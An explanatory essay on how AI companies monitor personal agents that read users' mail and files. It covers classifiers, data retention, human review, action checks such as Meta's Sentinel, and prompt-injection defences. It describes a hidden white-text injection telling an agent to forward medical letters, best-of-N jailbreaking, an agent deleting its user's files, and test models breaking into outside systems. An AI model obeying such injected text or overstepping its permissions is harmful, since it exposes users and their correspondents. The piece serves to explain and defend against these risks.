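# Safety monitoring of AI agents that read users' private data

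## What does a personal AI agent expose to the company that runs it?

A personal AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out multi-step tasks for a person through that person's own tools and accounts. Unlike a chatbot, which replies with text, an agent can search a mailbox, open an attachment, fill in a form on a website and send a reply itself. To do this, it needs access to the user's email, files, calendar or messages. An account that the user has given it access to is called a connected account. The company that runs the agent and its model is called the provider. Well-known providers include OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic.

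Misuse monitoring means checking for signs that a user is doing or planning serious harm, such as fraud or hacking. AI providers use classifiers for much of this work. A classifier is a model that sorts text, images or actions into categories such as harmful and harmless. A flag is a classifier's signal that something needs to be blocked or looked at more closely. Providers also rely on retention, which means keeping prompts, outputs and fetched material after the system has answered a request. These methods apply mainly to what users choose to type into a chatbot, but they may apply to anything an agent opens, including a mailbox, where other people wrote most of the messages.

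End-to-end encryption protects messages less once an agent can read them. Under this encryption, which WhatsApp uses, only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt a message, so the service that carries it cannot read it. But an agent that a user allows to read a conversation receives the decrypted text, and if the agent runs on its provider's computers, that text has left the encrypted channel. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says that messages people create and send with its Gemini app "are not end-to-end-encrypted by Google". Most ordinary email lacks end-to-end encryption, so the mail company can already read it. Adding an agent gives a second company access to the email or, if one company provides both the mailbox and the agent, gives that company a second use for it.

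### The agents in use in late 2026

Meta runs each user's copy of its agent, Muse, on a virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in software on Meta's servers. This machine holds the agent, the user's data and the credentials for every service the user connects. Users set limits for each service, such as whether Muse may only read email or also send it. Muse keeps working after they close the app. A separate agent on the same machine, the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet.

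Meta stresses that nobody else's agent can get into a user's machine. For the end of 2026, it plans a version that will encrypt the whole machine with a key that only the user holds, so that "not even Meta can access it". This suggests that Meta can access machines that lack such a key.

Meta released its AI agent Muse first in the United States, free for most uses, and says it designed Muse for billions of people worldwide. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Meta Muse Ranks Second in AI App Data Collection Comparison*, reports that Surfshark, a seller of privacy software, counted 31 types of data in Muse's privacy disclosures. Such a count measures what a company reserves the right to collect, but is a poor guide to how much data it collects or who reads it.

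OpenAI launched its agents, called dots, on September 29, 2026, and describes them as "always-on" in *Introducing dots*. According to the post's Japanese edition, *dots のご紹介* (2026), each dot has its own computer in the cloud, can work around the clock and connects to more than 4,000 apps. On December 2 the company opened them to Plus subscribers worldwide, including in Europe. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples of what a dot with access to a mailbox does without being asked. It catches an unexpected rise in the internet bill, or notices that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. To notice such things, an agent has to go through its owner's bills and receipts on its own initiative.

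ChatGPT, the product that dots belong to, can also run a standing task that responds to new messages in a connected Gmail account. OpenAI calls this "mailbox monitoring". The help pages under OpenAI's *ChatGPT* cover connections to bank accounts, patient records, meeting notes, Slack and Outlook, including shared mailboxes.

Google's closest equivalent is Gemini Spark, a test feature that works through a remote browser and a remote computer. The browser handles page content and the cookies that keep a user logged in to websites. The computer saves task-related files, which Google warns can include sensitive data from connected accounts. On a Mac, Spark can also work on local folders that the user adds. Anthropic's Claude also connects to mail, calendars and file stores. According to *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026), Muse and dots can both reach emails, logins and calendar events.

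### One insurance claim, step by step

Suppose Martin and his sister Ruth book a week in Lisbon, then cancel because Ruth falls ill. Martin's travel policy covers the illness of a close relative. He tells his agent to handle the claim, adds that everything it needs is in his email, and goes to work.

The instruction goes to the provider. The agent, running in the cloud, uses the permission Martin gave when he connected his mailbox to search it for the airline, the hotel and the insurer. One thread it finds, between Martin and Ruth, starts with flight times. Near the end, Ruth attaches a letter from her hospital and asks Martin not to tell their mother. The insurer needs only the date of an operation from the letter, which also gives a diagnosis, a list of medicines and a line about an earlier depression.

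When an agent reads a user's email, it fetches a copy and leaves the original on the mail company's servers. The text of the copy goes into the model's context, which is the text the model uses to produce its next step. Encryption can protect the email in transit and on disk. However, the email is readable in the memory of the AI provider's computers while the model processes it, unless the provider uses special hardware that prevents even the machine's operator from reading it.

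Now the agent compares the surgery date with the departure date. Its working notes are also data, and Google lists "model thinking steps" among the information it collects. A note that Ruth's surgery in March counts as a relative's illness would be a new record of her health that neither she nor her doctor wrote. If the policy is unclear, the agent may look up the terms online, and OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* warns that information in a conversation may help formulate a web search if the source allows one.

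Then the agent completes the insurer's form and attaches the letter. A safety check may run at this point. In Muse it is the Sentinel, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) has a heading for "a separate check before dots act". Neither company specifies there how much of an attachment the check processes. But the check needs some information about what the document is to assess whether it should go to this recipient, so it may well process the letter a second time.

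Finally, the agent tells Martin that it has filed the claim and enclosed the hospital letter as proof of Ruth's operation. That message stays in his chat history. If he has switched on the memory feature, which carries details from one conversation to the next, the agent may also save a note about Ruth's health in memory.

Quite a few people could now read some version of the letter, including the insurer's staff. The provider's automated systems have processed it, and its employees or contractors may see parts of it under rules that vary by company. Google asks users not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see. That advice is sensible for a chatbot but nearly useless for an agent, since Martin entered only a harmless request. If he had used a work account, his employer might also be able to read some of the letter. OpenAI lets authorized administrators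 on some company and university plans obtain activity records, which can include the request sent to an app and information from the response.

Martin could disconnect his mailbox that evening. The agent would lose access to it, but OpenAI explains that his existing chats and saved memories would remain until he deleted them separately. Ruth has no such controls, and nobody has told her there is anything to delete.

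### Instructions, retrieved content and actions

Martin's request was an instruction. The mail threads and the hospital letter were retrieved content, meaning anything the agent reads from connected accounts. The searches, the completed form and the message to the insurer were actions. All three kinds of data passed through the provider's systems within a few minutes, but each is evidence of something very different to someone looking for misuse.

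A user's instructions to an agent are better evidence of what he wants than the contents of his mailbox. A request to write to forty pensioners in the name of their bank shows that the user intends to impersonate the bank, and the forty drafts confirm it. A mailbox mostly contains what other people wrote to the user, which he may never have read, so a threat found there may be one he received rather than one he made.

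A provider can't always ignore the content an agent retrieves. "Reply to the last message and say yes" is innocent or criminal depending on the last message. A user who knew that the provider never checked retrieved content could also put his real instructions in a document and tell the agent to follow them. The safety argument for checking what the agent reads is strongest when the instruction is vague and the action could do damage.

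The same data can also move from one category to another. Ruth's letter began as retrieved content, became part of an action when the agent attached it, and was then summarized in the agent's answer. Such a move can change the rules that apply. OpenAI says it does not train its general models on data taken directly from connected Google apps, but one exception is data that ChatGPT includes in a response. Martin can keep that data out of training by turning off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". If he leaves it on, the line about Ruth's operation may no longer be excluded from training, because the agent repeated it.

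For safety purposes, the published terms tend to treat a user's prompts and the data an agent fetches alike. For Europe and the United Kingdom, Google defines "Gemini Apps information" to include both the user's prompts and information from connected apps, and it reserves the right to process all of it to detect fraud, abuse and security risks. In its European privacy policy, OpenAI says it prevents misuse "including by monitoring any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms". That wording doesn't distinguish what Martin typed from what his agent fetched. These terms limit what the companies may do, but the companies may monitor less in practice.

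Ruth is a correspondent, which here means a person whose messages or data are in a user's account but who did not choose the agent. She accepted no terms and has no settings page. Google acknowledges that it processes personal data about people like her, for example when it summarizes an email from a named contact. It asks users to respect others' rights and to upload only content they have permission to use. Ruth's privacy therefore depends on Martin, who had forgotten that the letter was in the thread.

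Her case is not rare. Meta advertises Muse with an example in which the agent remembers friends' dietary restrictions before it sends invitations to a dinner party. This is useful, but it also means the agent holds information about the friends that can reveal an illness or a religion. In *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, which examines OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT agent, the campaign group Privacy International asks what happens to "your data, your family's data, or your employer's data".

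Ruth took a risk when she sent the letter, since Martin could have forwarded it to anyone and his mail company has had a copy all along. But Martin would have had to decide to forward it, whereas the agent opened it because a search term matched. Agents working for millions of people will open a great many such letters without anyone deciding that they should.

### Four reasons for looking

Companies' checks serve at least four purposes, though companies like to call them all safety or protection. These purposes affect Martin and Ruth quite differently.

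The monitoring discussed here is meant to stop misuse by the user. Suppose Ruth was never ill and Martin had the agent forge the letter. The provider would then be looking for evidence against its own customer, who has good reason to hide it. Asking for his consent to each check would defeat the purpose of checking. Other purposes of monitoring are discussed below only where they use the same data.

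One purpose of monitoring is to protect the user from attacks hidden in what the agent reads. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in an email or on a web page, hoping the model will treat it as an instruction, for instance to forward every medical letter to a stranger. OpenAI warns that an agent with access to emails and files is exposed to such attacks, and it lists monitoring for them among its safeguards. Here Martin is the potential victim, and Ruth benefits from the check as much as he does. But the check has to cover the content the agent retrieves, because that content contains the attack.

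Providers also look for mistakes and misconduct by the agent. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* describes how Summer Yue, a Meta employee, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email and found it deleting files from her computer. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission* reports a complaint about Muse, but it is one writer's account and doesn't show how often this happens. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Fast Company Middle East that the consequences of agents' errors "aren't just a bad recommendation or a creepy ad". Asking users to approve every step helps only partly because, as Meta's executives conceded to Axios, people start to approve by reflex, so providers also use automatic checks. OpenAI distinguishes monitoring the agent's own behavior from preventing misuse. Its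 account of the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, the model behind dots, lists "additional protections against misuse" separately from monitoring that can stop unauthorized activity.

The last purpose is commercial, which covers training models, improving products and perhaps selling things. Meta says it does not share Muse conversations or the data on a user's machine with its advertising systems. But according to Axios, it may use the queries people send to its models unless they opt out. PC Gamer's *Google isn't scanning your Gmail to train Gemini* points out that Google does not train its models on the contents of people's inboxes. But Google offers Spark only to users who leave the "Keep Activity" setting on, and under that setting it uses their saved activity to train its models as well as to protect the public.

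Safety checks with different purposes can use the same data. A filter that scans every incoming message for hidden attacks already reads the text that a misuse check would need. The company could use it to monitor the user by adding a category to the classifier, without any new access to data. Google lists "updating safety classifiers" among its reasons for processing user data, so a conversation that one check has examined may help to build another.

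## How do companies monitor agents for misuse?

Companies look for and respond to misuse in five stages. The model itself refuses some requests. Classifiers check others while the agent works. Automated systems later search stored records for patterns across conversations and accounts. People review some of the cases these systems flag, and the provider may then warn, suspend or ban the user. Refusals and live classifiers can work without storing any data. The later checks depend on stored records, and they can expose an email to a reviewer who has no connection to its author.

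### From refusal to ban

Suppose the user in the earlier example, who wants to write to forty pensioners posing as their bank, has their addresses in a spreadsheet in his connected account. He tells his agent to email each of them and ask for their PIN.

The model may well refuse, because developers train models to turn down harmful tasks. It can consider everything in its context, which here means the instruction, the spreadsheet and any emails it has already drafted. Nobody else has to see this data, so refusal is the most private safeguard available, but it is not reliable enough to be the only one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports tests of an earlier agent that could browse the web and open connected accounts. The agent correctly refused 98.5% of tasks that would invade someone's privacy and 97% of prohibited financial tasks such as gambling. It refused 89% of high-stakes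 financial tasks such as account transfers, compared with 98% for an older OpenAI system, Operator o3. Today's models will score differently, but the drop shows that a newer model can refuse less reliably than the one it replaces.

A model also usually checks one conversation at a time. The fraudster could therefore ask for a polite letter in a bank's style in one chat and have the agent send it from another, where it would look like routine correspondence.

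Classifiers run during the request. A classifier typically scores a piece of text for each kind of harm, and the provider chooses the score at which the system blocks the request or raises a flag. What the classifier can detect depends on where the provider puts it. If it checks only prompts, it processes the instruction but not the drafted emails, which are in the model's output. It can also check tool calls, the messages through which an agent operates a mailbox or a browser, and these show that the agent is sending forty emails to forty addresses. To check the spreadsheet, it must also process retrieved content, which is what the tool sends back.

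OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes checks that apply when business customers connect ChatGPT to tools that OpenAI has not vetted. OpenAI screens prompts, blocks known malicious domains, checks actions that can change data, and moderates tool calls both during the request and afterwards. Moderating an email before the agent sends it is much more intrusive than blocking a domain, because it requires the email's text rather than just an address.

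Companies can review stored records to catch a fraudster who splits work between chats or accounts. For example, an automated system might find the same letter in a dozen accounts. Such a system can use instructions, outputs, logged actions and any retrieved content that the provider kept with the conversation. Anthropic says in *Covered Models*, a page of rules for its strongest models, that it keeps prompts and outputs from these models for at least 30 days and that automated safety systems assess retained data by default.

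Anthropic temporarily offers some business customers zero data retention (ZDR) on its generally available Covered Models. ZDR is a provider's contractual promise not to keep a customer's prompts and outputs after processing, with stated exceptions. Anthropic says ZDR affects only the retention and review of stored data. Its live classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic, including requests from ZDR customers.

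A person who reviews a flag has to work out what the user was doing. The user may work for the bank and be testing whether its customers fall for fraud. The prompt may not show this, but the user's mailbox might, so the reviewer has a reason to read the content the agent retrieved too. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would use both automated and human review to look for abuse of ChatGPT agent, and would use its investigators' findings to improve automated detection. The reviewer may work for an outside vendor, since OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) allows it to disclose personal data to vendors that provide "support and safety services".

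Human review intrudes much more on correspondents than a classifier does. A reviewer who opens Ruth's hospital letter will learn that she once had depression, whereas a classifier can score the letter without anyone finding out.

The provider can then warn the user, suspend or ban the account, and in some cases report the user to the police. It can base this decision on everything the earlier checks found, including retrieved content. The decision can also affect how long the provider keeps the data. OpenAI normally removes data within 30 days after a user deletes it, but it may keep the data longer if it has banned the content or the account for breaking its rules. Its policy sets no limit on how long.

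According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, when the company's automated systems flag a chat as a violation, it may keep the chat's inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. The page doesn't require a person to confirm the flag, so a classifier's mistake may be enough to extend retention from 30 days to two years.

### What four companies keep, and who may read it

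The table compares consumer plans, which individuals like Martin buy, with business plans, under which an employer or university signs the contract. Content is "ordinary" if no safety system has flagged it and no human reviewer has picked it out.

| Provider and plan | Ordinary content | Flagged or human-reviewed content | Who may read it | Connected mail and files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | No stated limit after a ban | OpenAI reviewers and vendors | Included in "Content", all of which OpenAI may monitor |
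| OpenAI, business | Workspace settings decide | Customer agreement decides | Workspace administrators; otherwise customer agreement decides | Same treatment as chat inputs |
| Anthropic, consumer | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years; scores up to 7 years | Not stated on the retention page | Not stated on the retention page |
| Anthropic, business | Agreement decides; at least 30 days for the strongest models | Up to 2 years; scores up to 7 years | Automated review by default for the strongest models; human access not stated on that page | Not stated on that page |
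| Google, consumer | 18 months by default; 72 hours with activity saving off | Up to 3 years after human review | Human reviewers, for some chats | Included in Google's European and UK terms |
| Google, business | Administrators decide, up to 36 months in the Gemini app | No separate period in the retention table | No human review without permission | Covered by the customer's data agreement |
| Meta, Muse | Not stated in the launch announcement | Not stated in the launch announcement | Policy bars Meta staff from users' machines | Stored on the user's virtual machine |

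OpenAI's consumer terms are the clearest about connected accounts. OpenAI's US policy and its *Europe privacy policy* (2026) both count "data from connected services" as part of the Content that the company may monitor, so it may monitor Ruth's letter for misuse once Martin's agent has fetched it. OpenAI also uses the information in ChatGPT's health feature to prevent misuse, though it doesn't train its foundation models on data synced from health accounts that users connect to ChatGPT.

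Anthropic's consumer retention page refers to "inputs and outputs" without mentioning connected accounts. Everything a model reads is an input, including an email the agent has fetched, so the two-year period may well apply to emails from a flagged user's correspondents. According to an Anthropic help page on model training, the conversations the company stores when users send feedback exclude raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless someone has copied it into the chat. A provider can therefore separate what a user typed from what the agent fetched, but Anthropic's retention page contains no promise to exclude fetched content from flagged chats.

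Google keeps consumer chats for 18 months by default, and users can shorten this to three months. But if a human reviewer has read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it, according to its Gemini help pages (Google, 2025). Google stores these chats separately from the user's account, which protects Martin more than Ruth, because a letter in the chat would still contain her name. Terms.Law (2026), a website that publishes automated assessments of companies' terms, found the three-year period still in force in June 2026. Reviewers also read chats to improve Google's products, so a long retention period doesn't mean that anyone suspected the user.

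Chats are kept for a much shorter period, 72 hours, if the user turns activity saving off. But Spark requires activity saving, so its users can't choose the shorter period, even though their chats are the most likely to contain other people's mail.

Meta gives no data retention period in its launch announcement for Muse. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, also found none for AI interactions in Meta's general privacy policy in July 2026, before Muse came out. The announcement doesn't describe any monitoring of users for misuse, but Meta probably does some, given how many people it expects to use Muse.

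Business customers get more control, but their data still passes through safety checks. Google promises in its *Generative AI in Google Workspace Privacy Hub* (2026) that no human will review customers' content without permission. Administrators choose whether the Gemini app deletes saved chats after three, 18 or 36 months, and they can keep conversations in Gmail and Docs indefinitely. An employer may therefore keep an employee's chats longer than Google would on a consumer plan.

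OpenAI's business terms also depend on how a company connects its files. With an ordinary app, ChatGPT fetches relevant passages when someone asks a question, and OpenAI does not copy them into a long-term index. It treats the passages like text typed into the chat, so they follow the workspace's retention settings. With a "sync" app, OpenAI indexes the files in advance and updates the index every hour, so it holds encrypted copies of passages that nobody has asked about yet.

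Ruth's protection depends on which company and plan Martin uses. If he ran the claim through a Google business account, no human at Google could review her letter without permission, but a reviewer might do so if he used his personal account.

Some providers also use flagged or private material to build better detectors. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* allowed the company to train models for its trust and safety team on flagged conversations, even though it did not otherwise train on users' chats without their agreement. Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* says that Google will reduce personal information in interactions that draw on connected apps, or apply other privacy techniques, before it trains generative models on them, "unless it's to address abuse or harm". Such exceptions are sensible because a fraud detector trained on text without names and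 account details may miss real frauds, but they leave users' data least protected when it is used for safety.

### Checking the action instead of the person

A company can control much of what an agent does without deciding whether its user is honest. Muse, for example, can't send anything out without approval from a separate agent called the Sentinel. According to Axios, Muse proposes an action and the Sentinel allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user. Users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time.

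*Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026), an article on the technology news site SiliconANGLE, explains how the Sentinel decides whether to allow an action. The Sentinel looks for an existing policy that authorizes the action and, if it finds none, requests the user's approval. Suppose Muse is about to upload Ruth's letter to the insurer's website. The upload goes ahead if Martin has already allowed uploads to this insurer for this claim. Otherwise, he gets a request for approval. The Sentinel needs the details of Muse's planned action and Martin's permissions, but not his message history or an opinion of his character.

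OpenAI trained the model behind ChatGPT agent to ask for confirmation before consequential steps. In the company's tests, it did so 91% of the time, rising to 99.9% for high-stakes messages and 100% for financial transactions. These confirmations depend on the model asking for them, whereas Meta's Sentinel is a separate agent from Muse. Meta's Tarek Sheasha told users that the agent "can't override" the Sentinel, so its checks should still apply if Muse makes a mistake or is hijacked. The approval request also goes straight to the user without passing through Muse's model, so the model can't reword it.

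ChatGPT agent had another safeguard, called Watch Mode. When the agent used its visual browser on a sensitive site, such as email, it paused if the user stopped watching. This is reasonable for a ten-minute task, but it would be impractical for an agent meant to work overnight, because the user would have to stay up to watch it.

The Sentinel leaves a gap because it asks for permission from the same person a misuse monitor would investigate. If Martin had forged the hospital letter, he would approve the upload, and the fraudster would approve all forty emails. OpenAI lists Watch Mode among its protections against harmful requests by users. It has the same weakness, although it slows large-scale fraud by forcing the criminal to stay at the screen.

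The provider can narrow this gap with its own rules, since a policy that authorizes a Muse action can come from the system as well as the user. Meta could limit how many strangers an agent may email in an hour, regardless of the user's instructions. This would hinder the bank fraud without anyone reading a message. It would also inconvenience people with legitimate reasons to send many emails, such as the secretary of a large choir, and it would not stop a fraudster who patiently targets one victim. Checks on actions are therefore good at limiting the scale of harm, but they are poor at detecting harm that looks like ordinary business.

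The Sentinel also doesn't guarantee privacy from Meta. David Singleton, a Meta vice president, acknowledged that staff could technically look inside a user's machine, although company policy forbids it. Meta gives users a complete audit trail of what Muse has done and plans to do. This is useful to Martin if something goes wrong, but it is also a detailed record of his and Ruth's affairs.

### Why defending the agent means reading the mail

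Suppose Martin's mailbox contains a message that looks like a hotel newsletter. At the bottom is an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI assistant to forward medical documents to a certain address for "verification". Martin's agent can read the instruction even though Martin can't see it. This kind of attack, called prompt injection, can work because the model receives the user's request and the email together as text, and sometimes follows instructions in the email as if they came from the user.

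Training a model to resist malicious instructions helps, but it isn't enough on its own. In OpenAI's 2025 tests of ChatGPT agent, the model ignored irrelevant instructions or attempts to extract data on 99.5% of synthetic web pages. In tests with its visual browser, it resisted 78% of attempts to extract data already in the conversation, but only 67% when it would have had to fetch the sensitive data first, compared with 75% for Operator o3. These tests covered the model alone, without OpenAI's other defenses. Still, Martin would be unwise to rely on training to protect his sister's medical history, since it failed a third of the time when the agent had to fetch the data.

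Providers therefore add separate filters. According to course slides from UT Austin, "A prompt-only defense asks the attacked component to police itself." The filter has to read the newsletter itself, because nothing else reveals the attack. Martin's instruction about the insurance claim is harmless, and the resulting action, an email with a medical attachment, may look much like what he asked for.

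Companies can rely less on reading the content if they limit what an agent can do unsupervised. Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two, a 2025 security guideline, an unsupervised agent should not combine three things: processing untrusted input, access to private data, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside world. An agent that manages a mailbox combines all three, and its input is untrusted because anyone can email its owner. Under the guideline, it needs a person's approval or some other reliable check.

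Muse may apply a version of this idea automatically. According to Vellum, a company that sells a rival agent, the Sentinel marks any process that has taken in untrusted content and then requires human approval for its external actions. This rule depends on where the text came from, so the system doesn't have to interpret it. But almost every useful email task starts with the agent reading something an outsider wrote, so a strict version of the rule would interrupt the user for approval on most of them. Content filters are attractive because most content is harmless and they let it through.

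Google checks for threats before Gemini carries out an action for a business customer. If it finds malicious content or suspicious activity, it tells the user and either excludes the content or blocks the action. OpenAI says it continuously monitors for prompt injection. Applied to the newsletter, such checks would test whether its text is meant to direct the agent, not whether Martin is a fraudster, which a misuse check would test.

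This difference should affect what happens after a match. Google can tell a user about an injection at once, because the user is the intended victim and wants to know. A provider investigating the bank fraud has good reason not to tell the user until it has acted. An injection filter can also discard the email after checking it, perhaps keeping a sample of the attack to recognize it next time. Investigating misuse requires connecting the evidence to an account and often keeping it for a while. If an injection filter wrongly rejects a real hotel newsletter, Martin may miss an offer on rooms, but he could lose his account over a wrong misuse flag.

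The two kinds of check can also interfere with each other. If a hidden instruction tells the agent to write a phishing email and the agent starts writing it, a misuse classifier that reads only the output will flag Martin's agent for fraud. To clear him, the provider has to know that the instruction came from the newsletter. The UT Austin slides recommend labeling the source of everything an agent reads, so that the system can distinguish a user's task from text that arrived from outside. The same labels would help a human reviewer see that Martin had not written the instruction or anything like it.

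## Why do companies say they must keep and compare users' data?

Companies say they must keep what users send because some misuse looks harmless when each request is viewed alone. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A system administrator might routinely ask any of these questions, but together they look more like preparation for a break-in.

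### What a single request can't show

Comparing requests can help a provider decide which users to investigate, but it proves little by itself. Suppose attackers ask a certain kind of question twice as often as other users do. One such question is very weak evidence, but ten independent ones would multiply the odds that the user is an attacker by about a thousand. If one user in 100,000 is an attacker, the probability would still rise to only about 1%. Real questions are weaker evidence than this because they aren't independent, and an administrator who asks the first will probably ask several of the others.

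Some attacks are spread over many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping the model will answer one. A classifier that keeps no record of earlier requests will treat the three-hundredth variation like the first. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites best-of-N jailbreaking as a reason for keeping data, along with espionage and extortion campaigns. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds people who coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research. It also argues that context helps distinguish misuse from legitimate work. For example, if the bank employee who tests whether customers fall for fraud had run similar tests for weeks, her next request would look less suspicious.

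Keeping and comparing users' data helps honest customers most when a thief is using their account. An API key is a secret code that lets a company's software use a model, and anyone who steals it can send requests in the company's name. Each request may look normal, so the provider needs a record of the account's past behavior to notice that it has changed. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blog post about that report, Anthropic has seen attackers use stolen accounts and keys against the customers who owned them, and it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time.

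This argument also applies to personal agents, perhaps more strongly. A thief who gets into Martin's agent account also gets his mailbox. If an agent that usually handles bills and travel bookings starts exporting ten years of email at night, a system with a record of its past actions could stop the export, which would protect both Martin and Ruth. But that system would need to know what the agent did and how much it fetched, not the text of Ruth's hospital letter.

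Stored records also let a company search again if the first search misses something. After scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into outside companies' systems in three incidents during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed some relevant transcripts, and that in August the company found a fourth break-in among them, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. These were its own test and training records, so they included no customer's mail. Still, the example weakens the case for a 30-day limit, which would have deleted the January transcripts by March. A longer period can always catch something that a shorter one misses, so the safety argument alone can't determine how long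 to keep records.

### What the threat reports document

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A Russian espionage group ran one of them, targeting more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group used Claude for almost every step, from choosing targets and sending phishing emails to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until it was no longer detected. The group exported whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. It also linked its own browsers to victims' WhatsApp accounts and copied their conversations, with read receipts turned off so the victims wouldn't notice.

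Anthropic's account of this case covers the group's workflows, its tools and the online handle of one operator, so the company's investigators must have seen much of what the group typed and what Claude produced. The account doesn't explain how the group was first discovered or how long it had been using Claude by then. The discovery came too late to protect the people whose mailboxes the group had already copied.

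The second case involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. During several break-ins, they also stole keys to AI services. One attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. Retention should help catch this kind of misuse, because the account had an innocent owner and presumably a normal pattern of use with which the attacker's requests could be compared. If Anthropic's monitoring ended the misuse, it did so only after about three weeks.

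The affiliates worked much faster. At one software company, they went from first access to bulk theft within hours. At another victim, they used a single stolen developer token to take full control of its cloud systems in about three hours. A system that compares requests over days can shorten a campaign like this and help investigators warn later victims, but it will rarely protect the first victim, so live classifiers have to do that.

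In November 2025, Anthropic reported a suspected state-sponsored campaign of largely autonomous attacks. By September 2026, it had found the same approach in every type of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. This strengthens the case for some monitoring across requests, since one person with a team of AI agents can now run a campaign that used to need many skilled people.

### The 30-day rule and its retreat

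Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It is the same model as Mythos 5 but has additional safeguards. Only approved partners may use Mythos 5. Anthropic required customers of both models to let it keep their prompts and outputs for at least 30 days, whether they used its own services or a cloud platform that resells the models. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned businesses that their negotiated zero-retention agreements would not cover traffic to either model and that they could not opt out. To keep zero retention, they would have to stay on older models.

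Under the rule, Anthropic's staff could not read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers could open them in certain circumstances, such as after a flag, and a log they could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic also promised not to train new models on the data. The rule did not affect ordinary consumers, whose conversations the company already kept. The dispute that followed was about businesses that had negotiated better terms than Martin could get.

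Within a day, Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule, Reuters reported on June 10, citing The Verge. The lawyers were concerned about customer data and confidential information. Microsoft was meanwhile offering the same model to its own cloud customers. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms also held back.

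In its August risk report, Anthropic defended the rule as essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests. It expected the rule to be unpopular and to endanger its business, "especially if competitors do not follow".

On August 19, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems compare related requests while OpenAI's staff receive only a limited signal about the type of risk. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that someone or something has to look across interactions, but disagreed that the provider must hold a readable copy to do so. The next day, Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote that anomalies are "much easier to detect over hours or days of behaviour" and that both companies had reached the same solution, as The Stack reported in *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*.

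Anthropic changed its policy on September 1, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* confirms. It announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it consulted more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100. The post mentions no group that represents consumers or the people who correspond with them.

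Anthropic has not dropped the requirement, despite the title of Willing's article. It added Fable 5.2 to its list of Covered Models on November 9, and the terms for that model still combine the 30-day minimum with temporary zero data retention (ZDR) for eligible businesses. These businesses can use ZDR only for their internal applications. The offer doesn't cover Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic may withdraw it.

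In mid-August Anthropic thought it could not do without the data, but by September 1 it was prepared to do without some of it before the replacement was ready. That is hard to reconcile with the word "essential." One reasonable explanation is that a large bank using Fable internally is less likely to plan an attack than an anonymous customer, and live classifiers still check its traffic. If so, the need for retention depends on the customer, and a rule for everyone went too far. ZDR still carries a risk, because a thief who stole the bank's keys could misuse them as easily as anyone else's, but Anthropic let the bank accept that risk. Neither company gave consumers the same choice. Axios notes that OpenAI's ZDR controls don't apply to its Free, Plus, Go or Pro plans.

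### Does this evidence justify keeping private mail?

Private mail is prominent in the espionage case, but the spies stole it from other people's accounts. They were not exposed by an email that a personal agent had fetched from their own mailboxes. They controlled their operation through workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and the ShinyHunters affiliates used stolen keys and automated agents. The evidence that reveals such operations is likely to be commands, malicious code and the agents' actions. These cases therefore support monitoring coding tools and API traffic much more directly than they support keeping letters like Ruth's.

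These two cases can't show what share of all misuse involves private mail or consumer agents. Anthropic warns that it chose the most notable and novel operations, which aren't typical. Its report also covers fraud, including a network of fake dating apps, and a fraudster may well prefer a consumer agent that already has access to email and contacts. The case of the forty pensioners is plausible, but a plausible case justifies retention less than a documented one does, particularly when most of the data belongs to other people.

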